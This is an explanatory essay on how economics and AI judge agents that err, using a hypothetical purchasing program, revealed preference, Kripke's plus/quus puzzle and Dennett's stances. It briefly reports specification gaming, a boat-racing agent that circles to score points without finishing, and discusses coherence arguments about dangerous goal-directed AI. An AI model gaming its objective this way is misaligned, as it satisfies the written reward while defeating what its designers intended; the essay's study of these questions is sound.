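# Interpreting agents that malfunction or fail to optimise, in economics and AI

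## What do "rational", "optimal" and "efficient" mean, and relative to what?

Economics and artificial intelligence describe agents in much the same way. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a shopper, a firm or a piece of software. The modeller specifies an objective and assumes that the agent's behaviour maximises it. Economists call the function that scores the outcomes a utility function, and AI researchers call it a reward function. The assumption makes behaviour predictable and provides a standard for judging it, but real agents often depart from it. Shoppers overpay, firms waste materials, and AI systems do things nobody asked of them. Whether such an agent still counts as rational, optimal or efficient depends on the standard behind each word, which differs from one word to the next.

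### The parts of a choice model

A hypothetical company has a program do its purchasing and instructs it to minimise cost. Two suppliers quote for every order, one at 90 and the other at 100, and which supplier is cheaper varies. Over 100 orders, the program picks the cheaper quote 90 times. In version A, the ten errors occur at random. In version B, the program errs on every order for printer toner, which makes up a tenth of all orders, and on no others.

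The program's options are the quotes it could accept. Constraints rule out some of these, since a supplier may have no stock or the order may have to go out today. Its beliefs are the prices it has on file, which may be out of date. Its specified objective is low cost, because that is the goal the company has stated for it, however the program behaves. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, for choosing a quote in each situation. The two versions have the same specified objective but different policies.

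*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the method of economics, describes the standard model as one in which constraints, beliefs and preferences together determine a choice. The agent chooses whatever it ranks highest among the options it believes are available. If the ranking is complete (it compares every pair) and transitive (anyone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries also prefers cherries to strawberries), then numbers can represent it, at least when there are finitely many options. For example, one could write the options on lined paper, with better ones higher up, and number the rows from the bottom. Those numbers are a utility function. They show rank, not pleasure or usefulness, so saying that someone maximises utility means only that the person ranks no feasible option above the one chosen. When outcomes are uncertain, the model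 weights each outcome's utility by its probability and ranks actions by the total.

### Consistent, best, free of waste

"Rational" has a thin sense and a thicker one. In the thin sense, it means consistency. An agent that chooses x when y is available should not later choose only y from a menu that includes both. The usual argument for transitivity is that a person who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x would pay a small fee for each of three swaps and end up with the original item and less money. Consistency places almost no limits on what an agent may prefer. The chapter's example is a man who would rather eat mouse droppings than carrots. His preference is not irrational under the model unless he also prefers to be healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which values are appropriate.

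In the thicker sense, an agent is rational if it serves its ends well. Doyle's *Rational Decision Making* (1998) defines its subject as choosing in a way that properly accords with the decision maker's preferences and beliefs. The philosopher Thoma traces both senses to the same mathematics. If the utility function expresses ends that the agent already has, maximising it means pursuing those ends well; if the function only summarises the agent's preferences, the same axioms require those preferences to be coherent. The theory does not prescribe any particular end on either reading.

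Even the thin test needs something from outside the choices. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to objectives, values or norms. If we describe the purchasing program's options only by price, version B is inconsistent, since it takes 90 over 100 on most orders and 100 over 90 on the rest. If we also include the product, version B is consistent, because it always prefers the cheaper paper and the more expensive toner. The right description depends on whether the difference between toner and paper is a good reason to want a higher price, and we can't learn that from the record of orders. Version A is inconsistent under both descriptions, because it treats identical orders differently. Indifference between the suppliers is a poor explanation for its switching, because an indifferent buyer would have no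 reason to choose the cheaper one nine times in ten.

"Optimal" means best for a given objective under given constraints. It also depends on whose information we use to judge the choice. The chapter's example is Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. He could elope with her, which he would much prefer, but he doesn't know she is alive. His choice is optimal given his beliefs but far from optimal given the facts. The purchasing program would be in the same position if a supplier raised a price overnight and the file still showed the old one.

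"Efficient" means "without waste". The standard analysis for firms goes back to the economist Michael Farrell in 1957. According to *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement* (Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, 2004), a business is technically efficient if it wastes no resources, and cost-efficient if it also uses the right mix of resources at current prices. Every order in the example arrives complete and nothing spoils, so the program is technically efficient. Its loss comes entirely from price, because it spends 9,100 to fill 100 orders that could be filled for 9,000, a cost efficiency of 98.9%.

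| Policy over 100 orders | Consistent if price alone distinguishes options? | Consistent if product counts too? | Total cost | Cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheaper quote | Yes | Yes | 9,000 | 100% |
| Version A | No | No | 9,100 | 98.9% |
| Version B | No | Yes | 9,100 | 98.9% |
| Always the dearer quote | Yes | Yes | 10,000 | 90% |

A buyer that always accepts the highest quote passes both consistency tests, even though it does its job as badly as possible given the quotes. Version A spends 900 less of the company's money than this buyer, but fails both tests.

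Economists also apply "efficient" to how a market allocates goods. An outcome is efficient if no rearrangement could make someone better off and nobody worse off, and allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that a market realises. (Farrell used the same term for a firm's mix of inputs.) Suppose a unit of toner is worth 120 to the company and costs either supplier 80 to make. Any sale then creates a gain of 40. At a price of 90, the company keeps 30 and the supplier 10; at 100, each keeps 20. Version B's toner purchases are therefore fully efficient for the market, although they are bad for the company. If the more expensive supplier charged more because it used more labour and material, the same purchases would waste those extra resources.

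Efficiency also doesn't guarantee that the work is worth doing. The textbook chapter *Efficiency Measures* compares firms to runners, for whom a moderate pace in the right direction is better than full speed off course. For example, a company that buys toner at the lowest possible price still wastes its money if it has already scrapped the printers that use it.

### Which objective?

Much confusion about erring agents comes from using "the objective" for several different things. The company specified one objective, low cost. An outsider who saw only version B's orders would infer another, low cost on everything except toner. At the end of the year, the company will judge the purchases by a third objective that it perhaps never wrote down, such as working printers at a reasonable price. If the cheap toner clogs the machines, the program's toner orders fail the specified objective but serve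 the one the company cares about.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) draws this distinction for machine learning. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, for instance that a robot move a mug quickly without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula the designer writes, perhaps a penalty for slowness and another for coming too close to objects. The revealed specification is what the system does. In one example, a program playing a boat-racing game earned the most points by circling in a harbour, repeatedly setting the boat on fire, and never finishing the race. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the objective as written without bringing about the intended outcome. The program did well by the design specification but badly by the ideal one, so it is a poor example of an agent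 failing to optimise.

People have no designer, so economists work with two of the three. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) separates revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what someone did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Its evidence comes from four American companies that changed the default for their retirement savings plans. Six months after being hired, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined the plan when joining took a form, and between 86% and 96% had joined when the company enrolled everyone who did not object. If these choices are read as revealed preferences, most employees had little interest in saving under the first default but were keen to save under the second. A change in paperwork is unlikely to have changed what people want that much.

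*Debiasing or regularisation?* (Sugden, 2022) disputes the idea that people have true preferences hidden by their errors. The axioms of rational choice require a person to act on some consistent ranking, but they do not specify which one. Calling a choice biased requires a standard of correctness, which the axioms do not supply. In Sugden's example, a prizewinner can take €100 for certain or an even chance of €250 or nothing. The winner may gamble when thinking of both sums as gains, but refuse when thinking of the €100 as already in hand. Sugden sees no fact about which choice reflects the person's true preference. This is a strong argument against inferring errors from inconsistent choices alone, but it is weaker where a standard exists independently of the chooser, as when a company has given a program a job.

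An agent's written instructions may describe the job poorly. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose online checkout keeps timing out and who asks a coding agent for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most timed-out payments have gone through, so an agent that does exactly as asked charges customers twice. In 100 recorded sessions between users and agents, 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. On the paper's 64 tasks built around such gaps, the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they received the partial instruction instead of the full specification.

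Here the project sets the standard, and the user may be wrong about it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, uses a narrower standard. It separates failures to do what the developer said from failures to understand what the developer meant, and it records either kind only when the developer pushes back in the conversation. A double charge that no one noticed would count as a failure for Liu and colleagues but would not appear in the session study.

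### Four readings of the same errors

Even if low cost is the right objective, the program's ten errors have several possible explanations. They may be noise, where the program compares the quotes correctly but at random places the wrong order. They may come from limited capacity, if comparing quotes takes time or computation the program lacks. A part may have broken, such as the table that holds the toner prices. Or the program may be optimising for a different objective, under which paying more for toner counts as success.

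Each version fits more than one of these readings. Random errors suggest noise, but a loose connection could also cause them, and a buyer who wanted to keep a second supplier in business might deliberately give it a tenth of the orders, chosen at random. Version B's regularity rules out simple noise but leaves the other explanations open. For example, one supplier might price toner per cartridge and the other per box, in which case the program's only fault would be that it cannot convert between the two.

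Real shopping agents make similar mistakes. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed AI models a mock web shop with eight listings that were identical except that one cost less. The models had to choose a good product for a typical person, so the cheapest listing was the only sensible choice. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of that year, missed it in 9.3% of trials when the discount was 1%, and in 1.2% when it was 10%. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older Anthropic model, missed it in 63.7% and 32.5% of trials at the same discounts. Errors that become less frequent as the discount grows fit noise or limited capacity better than a preference for high prices.

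The models' explanations for their misses are more mixed. Some models treated all the listings as the same, which suggests limited perception. Some identified the cheapest listing but bought another without giving a reason. Others gave a reason, such as that the low price was probably a display error, in which case any error lay in a belief. The reason a model gives for its choice may not be what caused it, but the variety of explanations is a reason not to assume that a single mechanism produces all of an agent's errors.

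A separate experiment by Allouah and colleagues shows how easily a quirk can be mistaken for a goal. They varied positions, prices and ratings at random and fitted a utility function to the choices. For GPT-4.1, a product in the top row could cost 91% more than the same product in the bottom row and be just as attractive. Taken literally, the fitted function implies that GPT-4.1 values screen position enough to pay nearly double for it. An instruction to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect.

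The right remedy depends on how we interpret the errors. If version A's errors are independent slips, the company can run each decision three times and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. In version B, repeating the toner decision gives the same wrong answer each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated sampling often repairs AI models' inconsistent failures, and it associates consistent failures with pursuit of the wrong objective. That association is only a presumption, because a missing unit conversion, as in version B, can cause errors just as consistent as those caused by a wrong objective.

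If the program's capacity is limited, the company could pay for more computation or for quotes in a standard format, but it might sensibly do neither. The errors cost an average of 1 per order, so checking every order loses money if each check costs more than 1. In version B, a check on toner alone is worth up to 10 each time. If a part of the program has broken down, the company needs to find and replace it, and more computing time will not help. *AgentRx* (2026), a scheme for diagnosing failed runs of AI agents, similarly has separate categories for a service that could not be reached, output that the agent misread, and a wrong objective adopted through misunderstanding the user. If the program has a different goal, extra capacity may make matters worse, because the program would pursue that goal more effectively.

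Some remedies work even when the cause of a mistake is unknown. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, reviewed research on consumers who fail to act on available information and found that most of the highly cited papers presume one mechanism or lump several together. They argue that identifying the mechanism matters a great deal for policies that target one cause, and less for policies that steer people firmly towards better options. The company could block any order above the lowest quote without knowing why the program places such orders, but a clearer price display would help only if the program has trouble reading prices.

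If the company needs to know the cause, it will usually have to change the situation and observe what the program does. Suppose version B always buys the more expensive toner, whichever supplier offers it, which rules out loyalty to one firm. It may be reading toner prices with the sign reversed, or it may be treating a high price as evidence of quality. It would choose a third quote of 150 in either case, so adding that quote would not distinguish the two explanations. Giving it proof that all the cartridges come from the same factory would, because a buyer seeking quality would switch to the cheapest, while a program with a reversed sign would keep overpaying. Past orders cannot settle the cause, since some utility function fits any record of behaviour. Calling the reversed sign a fault also assumes a view of what the program is supposed to do.

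## Can any behaviour be described as maximising something?

Any behaviour can be described as maximising something if the utility function can depend on anything. The purchasing program chose between two quotes on each of 100 orders, so it could have produced 2^100 different sequences of choices, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to the sequence the program did produce and 0 to every other sequence. The program maximises this function perfectly, even though it made errors. A utility function can be constructed in the same way for version A, for version B, for a buyer that always takes the more expensive quote and for one that chooses by tossing a coin.

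Two utility functions can fit the first 100 orders perfectly and still predict different choices for order 101. Suppose that order is for paper, with quotes of 90 and 100. One function assigns 1 to the old record followed by the cheaper quote, and the other assigns 1 to the old record followed by the more expensive quote. Nothing in the record favours either function. The plain description "takes the cheaper quote except on toner" is more useful, because a single purchase of paper at the higher quote would refute it.

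### Maximising money and maximising utility

Economists have long argued about whether people maximise, and part of the dispute comes from conflating two claims. *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (Hodgson, 2012) distinguishes the claim that people maximise manifest payoffs (explicit rewards such as declared sums of money) from the claim that they maximise utility, which nobody can observe.

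Experiments have refuted the claim about payoffs. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. Hodgson cites studies by Joseph Henrich and colleagues in which players rarely reached that outcome and patterns of play varied across cultures.

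These results don't refute the claim that people maximise utility. A responder who turns down money may value fairness or honour more. Some people prefer $10 for certain to a 2% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. We can still describe them as maximising utility if we add a dislike of risk to their utility function. Hodgson notes that Paul Samuelson, one of the founders of modern consumer theory, recognised in 1937 that utility maximisation might be compatible with every kind of observable behaviour.

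An earlier paper with the same title, by Hodgson (2003), gives an example from political science. Some early models assumed that people weigh the time and effort of voting against the benefit to themselves, which is tiny in a large electorate, and predicted that nobody would vote. When large numbers of people voted anyway, theorists kept the assumption of utility maximisation but added that people get satisfaction from casting a vote. The turnout figures had refuted one model, but not the general principle of utility maximisation. Hodgson concludes that the predictions come from the additional assumptions.

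The claim that the purchasing program maximises its payoff is false the first time it pays 100 instead of 90. The claim that it maximises utility can't be shown false, because we can always suppose that the program prefers something about the more expensive supplier. In *Macaulay's Problem*, Hudík names this dilemma after the historian Lord Macaulay, who observed that "men always act from self-interest" is true only if self-interest covers every possible motive, and then it means only that people do as they choose.

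### Untestable, but perhaps not a tautology

In 1981 the economist Lawrence Boland argued that it was futile to criticise the assumption that everyone maximises something. As Hodgson explains the argument, a critic who claims to have found a consumer who maximises nothing can't rule out that the consumer is maximising something the critic has overlooked. The critic would have to check every quantity that could matter to a person, which is impossible. Boland nevertheless denied that the assumption is a tautology like "a triangle has three sides", because it could be false even though nobody could show that it was.

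Whether the maximisation assumption could be false depends on what "maximise" means. If it only means that some function fits the behaviour, the assumption is a tautology, because the 0-and-1 construction provides such a function for any behaviour. Boland's position makes sense only if maximising requires something more, such as that a preference inside the agent produces its choices, or that the choices fit a single ranking of a fixed list of options.

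Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, use the definition based on a single ranking and find a gap in Boland's logic. Boland had reasoned that nobody can refute the claim that there is something an agent maximises, because there are infinitely many candidates to check. Their counterexample is the claim that everyone brought up outside a clinic inhaled, during their first year, some pollutant that makes everyone exposed to it at that age completely bald by 25. This claim also says that something exists and ranges over infinitely many cases, but one 26-year-old with hair who was brought up outside a clinic refutes it.

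They also reject the economist Bruce Caldwell's objection that the hypothesis is like saying people maximise "glitch" when nobody knows what glitch is. An observer can check whether choices fit a single ranking without knowing what the ranking is about.

Even so, Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is untestable, because an observer cannot be sure what the options are. In one example, a diner sometimes picks beef stew over rice salad and sometimes picks the salad over the stew. No strict ranking of the two dishes fits these choices. But the diner eats stew on cold days and salad on hot ones, so a ranking of "stew in cold weather", "salad in cold weather" and so on fits perfectly. An apparent inconsistency may therefore mean that the diner is inconsistent or that the observer has described the options wrongly. The observer can never rule out every other description, because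 there are infinitely many. Only someone who controlled every conceivable feature of the situation, and knew it, could refute the hypothesis.

This conclusion is less damaging than it sounds. As the paper acknowledges, every empirical test relies on background assumptions that could be wrong. In practice, a new description of the options can be judged by whether it leads to predictions of its own. Including the weather in the description of the diner's options passes this test, because anyone can use the forecast to predict what the diner will order tomorrow. Relabelling each of the purchasing program's errors as "order 37" or "order 62" also removes the inconsistency, but we can't use those labels to predict what the program will do on order 101.

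An example that Dasgupta and colleagues take from Sen shows why choices alone cannot settle which description is right. A party guest takes an apple from a tray that holds several apples, oranges and pears, but takes an orange from a tray that holds one apple and several oranges. The guest is inconsistent if the options are just fruits, but consistent if taking the only apple is rude and therefore a different option from taking one of many. An observer has to know something about manners to tell which description applies, which is what Sen means by a reference to something outside choice.

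Sen (1995), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, still accepts practical reasons for using consistency conditions. Other theorists have tried to build the outside reference into the theory. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, agrees with Sen that judging someone irrational requires looking at their motivations. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, define a version of rationalisability conditional on external norms. In the purchasing example, the company might have a written rule against taking a supplier's last carton. One could then ask whether the program's choices fit a single ranking once those cartons are excluded. The rule exists independently of the orders, so the company can check whether the expensive purchases coincide with low stock.

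### The blue-minimising robot

A utility function can fit an agent's behaviour without describing what produces it. Alexander (2011), in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, imagines a robot that rolls forward, sweeps its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser wherever the blue value passes a threshold. An observer would conclude that its goal is to destroy blue objects. But in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram, the robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, to no effect. If someone fits its camera with a lens that inverts colours, it shoots yellow objects and makes no attempt to remove the lens. Adding a separate module with human-level intelligence and explaining holograms to the robot doesn't change its behaviour, because it still runs the same firing code.

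Alexander concludes that the robot executes a behaviour and maximises nothing. Crediting it with a more complicated goal, such as minimising whatever looks blue to its current camera, except for holograms, would be like bending a curve to pass through every data point. If there was a goal, it belonged to the robot's makers. Perhaps the US Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists who wore blue uniforms and had no holograms or lenses.

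The example works because we know the robot's entire program and can see what happens when its surroundings change. "It minimises blue" is a meaningful hypothesis because it implies that a robot that understood projectors would destroy the projector. The robot's behaviour refutes this hypothesis. Hudík gives an economic case with the same structure. A consumer who always buys equal amounts of two goods behaves as if maximising the smaller of the two amounts. If one good becomes free, maximising that utility function would allow the consumer to take extra units of it, but a consumer who follows the equal-amounts rule still takes equal amounts.

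The purchasing program's behaviour could diverge from its makers' goal in a similar way. Suppose it compares only the unit prices on the quotes. One supplier charges 90 with delivery included, and the other starts charging 85 plus 15 for delivery. The program now chooses the second supplier and pays 100. An agent that was itself trying to keep costs down, and knew about the delivery fee, would add it to the price before comparing the quotes.

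An agent that plans ahead may also lack a clear goal in the world. In a comment on Alexander's post, Wei Dai replaced the robot with one that models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts the effect of each shot and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot does maximise something, but the world is not a grid of cells with intrinsic colours, so it is unclear what its goal is in the world itself.

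### Coherence arguments about AI

The trivial construction also matters in a debate about the dangers of advanced AI. Coherence arguments hold that an agent which departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better. People could not expect to spot such lapses in a much more intelligent AI system, because the system would have spotted them too. Many researchers infer that such a system will look like an expected utility maximiser, and they consider maximisers dangerous.

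The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects to part of this reasoning. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), defines a utility function over histories, where h is everything that has happened so far and a is the next action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a utility function gives an agent one point for each step on which it follows its policy and none for any other step. The agent can't make up a point lost by departing from the policy, because no step is worth more than one. Every deterministic policy therefore maximises some utility function. The same holds for a policy that involves coin tosses if we count the result of each toss as part of the history. Unlike a function built from a past record, this one can be used to predict behaviour in new situations, but only because we copied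 the policy into it, so anyone who has the policy could make the same predictions without the function.

Shah concludes that being an expected utility maximiser, in this sense, does not make a system goal-directed. The usual mathematical basis for expected utility is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which an agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility. Most of those axioms concern probabilities. If we see an agent produce just one history in a deterministic world, the only requirement left is that its preferences be transitive, which we can always satisfy by ranking the observed history above the others.

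Katja Grace discusses the objection in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), using the example of a creature that only twitches. Its behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility if it values exactly those twitches. Such a creature might seem to be the victim of a money pump, a series of trades that returns an agent to where it began with less money. But Grace points out that a traveller who flies to Rome and back also ends up at home with less money, and has no reason to feel exploited, because they wanted the trip.

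Grace replies that coherence still pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour, even though it does not logically require it. This is most plausible for an agent that already cares about some outcome. A purchasing program that had the goal of saving money and could revise its own rules would have a reason to correct its toner orders, but one that valued its exact sequence of orders would not.

Another reply appeals to how developers train AI systems. If they reward an agent for the result of a task, they favour strategies that reach the result over strategies that go round in circles, even if some exotic utility function might fit the circling. This is a good reason to expect some AI agents to pursue outcomes, but it rests on the training, not on the coherence theorems. Shah's argument is compatible with this reply. He rejects the claim that intelligence alone implies goal-directedness,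 but his post does not dispute that humans are likely to build goal-directed agents.

### Restrictions that restore content

To say anything testable about an agent, we have to restrict which utility functions we accept. The table below shows which versions of the purchasing program remain rationalisable under different restrictions. We assume that the two suppliers' products are identical and that the utility function never gives both quotes the same score. Without the second assumption, a function that scored everything equally would fit any behaviour.

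| What the utility function may look like | Version A | Version B | Always the dearer quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Never changes, but may depend on the date of the order | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Depends only on price, but may change between orders | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Never changes and depends only on price | Ruled out | Ruled out | Fits |
| Never changes and depends only on price and product | Ruled out | Fits | Fits |
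| Never changes, depends only on price and product, and always favours a lower price | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

**Fixing the objective in advance** is the most demanding restriction. If the company states before the first order that the program should minimise cost, any purchase above the lowest quote is evidence that it does not. With money as the objective, the same restriction rules out rejecting a positive offer in the ultimatum game. The timing matters because an objective chosen afterwards can fit every error. AI researchers face a related problem when they try to separate an agent's reward function from its planner, which turns that function into a policy.

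**A limited domain of outcomes** restricts what the utility function may depend on. If only price and the product's own features count, an agent should not pay more for something because it appears in the top row of a web page, as GPT-4.1 did in the shopping experiments by Allouah and colleagues. If only final outcomes count, Shah's construction no longer works for every policy, because it assigns value to the actions themselves. The domain can also be too narrow. A function that depended only on a traveller's final location and bank balance would rule out paying for a return trip to Rome.

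**Stability over time** requires the utility function to stay the same. If only price counted, a buyer that chose the cheaper quote until June and the more expensive one from July would violate this condition. But the condition rules out no behaviour unless the function's domain is also limited. Hodgson writes utility as U = f(X, E), where X is what a person consumes and E is the environment. Even if f never changes, the environment never repeats itself exactly, so any apparent reversal could be a response to some difference in E. Similarly, if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, one can always say that the C in the last comparison was slightly different because it was offered at a different time.

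Hudík's solution is to apply the model to markets instead of individuals. If the price of bread rises and one person buys more, that person's tastes may have changed. If the whole market buys more, many people's tastes are unlikely to have changed at once, so Hudík would count the result as evidence against the model. This assumes that the number of buyers has not changed and that bread is not one of the rare goods for which theory allows demand to rise with price. The approach also works only if individual quirks are mostly independent. If a thousand companies used copies of version B, they would all overpay for toner, and the average would look like a widespread taste for expensive toner.

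**Monotonicity** requires that more of a good thing always be better. For the purchasing program, the good thing is money left over after an order. Monotonicity rules out paying 100 for toner that is available at 90. Unlike a fixed objective of minimum cost, it allows a buyer to pay 100 for delivery tomorrow instead of 90 for delivery next week, as long as the domain includes delivery times. For choices under budgets, stability and monotonicity together lead to the test known as GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. However, more is not always better for an agent. Monotonicity would rule out refusing a free pallet of toner, even if the company had nowhere to store it.

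## What makes a departure a malfunction and not a different goal?

We can test claims about an agent by restricting its utility function, but someone has to choose the restrictions. When version B of the purchasing program takes the more expensive toner, it violates the restriction that a lower price is always better. Either the program is faulty or the restriction never described its goal. We need a reason to keep the restriction before we can call the purchase a malfunction.

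The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that such reasons are hard to find, even for a calculator. His book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) develops a sceptical argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's example concerns someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. When asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic objects that, given what the person has always meant by "plus", the right answer is 5. Perhaps "plus" stood for a different function, quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* defines as follows:

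x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All the person's past answers fit both functions. The sceptic admits the suggestion is wild and does not question the person's memory or arithmetic. The challenge is to name a fact about the person that makes it true that they meant plus and not quus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), such a fact must single out addition for every pair of numbers. Many philosophers add that it must show why the person ought to answer 125, not just that they will, though others deny that meaning carries such obligations.

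A calculator might seem easier, because we can open it up. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, sets out why Kripke thought the problem remains:

1. An abstract program for addition gives the right sum for every pair of numbers and cannot break down.
2. A physical calculator matches that program imperfectly, because it can break down or malfunction.
3. To say that the calculator adds, we therefore have to set some of its outputs aside as breakdowns.
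4. Which outputs we set aside depends on which function we think it computes. A calculator that shows 5 for 68 + 57 could be a broken adding machine or a quus machine in perfect order.
5. We need to idealise the calculator's behaviour to find out its function, but we need to know its function to idealise its behaviour.

More data would not help identify the calculator's errors. A complete list of its dispositions, meaning what it would do with any input in any condition, would include what it does when it is hot, worn or short of memory, but the list would not mark those outputs as errors.

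Version B raises the same problem. It follows the rule "take the lower quote" with ten errors in 100 orders, and the rule "take the lower quote, except on toner, where you take the higher" with none. The two rules also disagree about what would count as a mistake in future. If the program bought the cheaper toner one day, it would be getting the order right under one rule and wrong under the other. (AI researchers have a formal version of this problem, in which behaviour alone does not fix an agent's goal.)

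The simpler rule may not be the one the agent is following. In the purchasing example, "take the lower quote" is simpler than a rule with an exception for toner, but a programmer might have written that exception on purpose, and then the simpler description would be false. Kripke also considers simplicity as an answer and rejects it.

### Ideal conditions, designers and ancestry

Some philosophers reply that a calculator adds if it would give the right sums under ideal conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Kripke's sceptic rejects the same reply about people. If we describe the ideal conditions physically, for example as a brain with enough extra matter to handle enormous numbers, nobody knows what a person with such a brain would answer, and they might go insane. If we instead describe the conditions as ones in which people can carry out their intention to add,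 we assume the intention we were trying to establish.

Consistent errors cause a further difficulty. Someone who always answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6 seems to be adding badly. But if we infer the rule from their dispositions, we have to say they are correctly following a different rule. Similarly, if version B overpays for toner because its code contains a reversed sign, faster hardware and unlimited time would not change its orders. Correcting the sign would, but we can treat the corrected program as the ideal one only if we have already decided that the sign is a fault.

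For machines, a more natural answer is that designers and users determine what counts as an error. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discusses a device that detects quarters (US 25-cent coins). If a worthless metal slug sets it off, we say the device made a mistake. But Dennett argues that only the shared intentions of its designers, builders, owners and users make it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector.

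This reply works well for the purchasing program, because the company told it to minimise cost. It does not answer Kripke's sceptic, who can ask what makes it true that the manager meant "cheapest" and not "cheapest except on toner". That question is a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but much less of one for a company checking its orders. Anyone who accepts that the manager's words mean something can judge the program by them, because what the words mean does not depend on what the program does.

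A more practical difficulty is that designers and users may want different things. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) repeats Dennett's example of someone who buys an old-fashioned iron to use as a doorstop. If its base is warped, the iron is defective by its maker's standard but not by its new owner's.

Living things have no designer, so the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander look to their history to determine what their parts are for. In Neander's account, a biological part malfunctions when it cannot do what natural selection favoured it for. A heart that cannot pump blood is defective, whatever anyone intends, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood.

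A history of selection may still fit more than one function. Suppose the company had tried many programs on orders for paper and kept the one that spent least. Version B and a program that always takes the lower quote would have spent the same amount, so the trials would not show whether the company had selected its program for buying cheaply or for buying paper cheaply.

Selection can also favour errors. An animal that falls ill after one meal may avoid every similar food from then on. Most of those foods may be harmless, but if there is plenty else to eat, the animal loses little by avoiding them and might save its life. Its belief that they are poisonous is false, yet the mechanism that produced it is doing what selection favoured.

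In Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, the standard of correctness comes from a community's practice rather than from a fact about the individual. We may say that someone means plus if their answers agree with ours in enough cases.

### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asks which assumptions best predict what a system will do. His main example is a chess computer, whose moves an opponent could try to predict from any of three stances.

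From the physical stance, we predict what a computer will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. We assume nothing about what the computer is for, so we can predict that it won't work with flood water inside it. Dennett holds that only this stance can predict a malfunction, unless someone designed the system to fail after a certain time, in which case failing is part of how it works.

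From the design stance, we assume that every part does its job. Someone who knows a chess computer's program can predict its next move without knowing anything about the circuits, as long as nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, we also assume that the design is optimal, so we predict the most rational move given the computer's goals, its information and the rules of chess. This prediction can be wrong if a part breaks or if the program has a weakness.

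The intentional stance can still work when an agent makes some errors. Dennett predicts that more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians would say thirty-five if asked what seven times five is. The rest might mishear, refuse to cooperate or misspeak. Similarly, we can predict that version A will usually take the lower quote, but not which ten orders it will get wrong.

Dennett says that when an intentional prediction fails, we first revise our view of what the agent knows or how it weighs its goals, and only later question its rationality and fall back on the design stance. If the design stance fails because a part has broken, we fall back on the physical stance. For version B, we might first suspect an outdated price file, then a preference for expensive toner, and only then read the code and find the reversed sign. In version A, the code may be correct while a loose connection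 disrupts the comparison whenever the machine gets hot, and we could then predict which orders go wrong only from the physical stance.

Following this sequence makes an observer more likely to infer a different goal than a malfunction. An observer who assumes that version B prefers expensive toner can predict its orders as well as an engineer who has found the reversed sign, and so has no reason to look further. Dennett regards the choice of stance as pragmatic, neither right nor wrong in itself. Successful prediction therefore shows that the intentional stance is useful for a system, which is why AI researchers have built measures of goal-directedness on that stance. But successful prediction does not show that the system is working properly.

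Dennett sees a limit to adding exceptions. If a creature applied a rule of logic to some subjects but not to others, we could credit it with a separate rule for each subject on which it reasons correctly. Each added rule makes predictions more cumbersome, and eventually it is easier to describe the creature's design. One exception for toner is manageable, but if the program also overpaid for staples on Tuesdays and for envelopes in odd-numbered months, reading its code would be simpler than listing its preferences.

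The design stance depends on knowing what the parts are for. Vermaas and colleagues recount a dilemma that the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker raised in 1987. If malfunction depends on the intentions of designers or users, we cannot say that organisms malfunction without inventing intentions for them, although Dennett says natural selection designed them. If it does not depend on intentions, the design stance may be no different from the physical stance.

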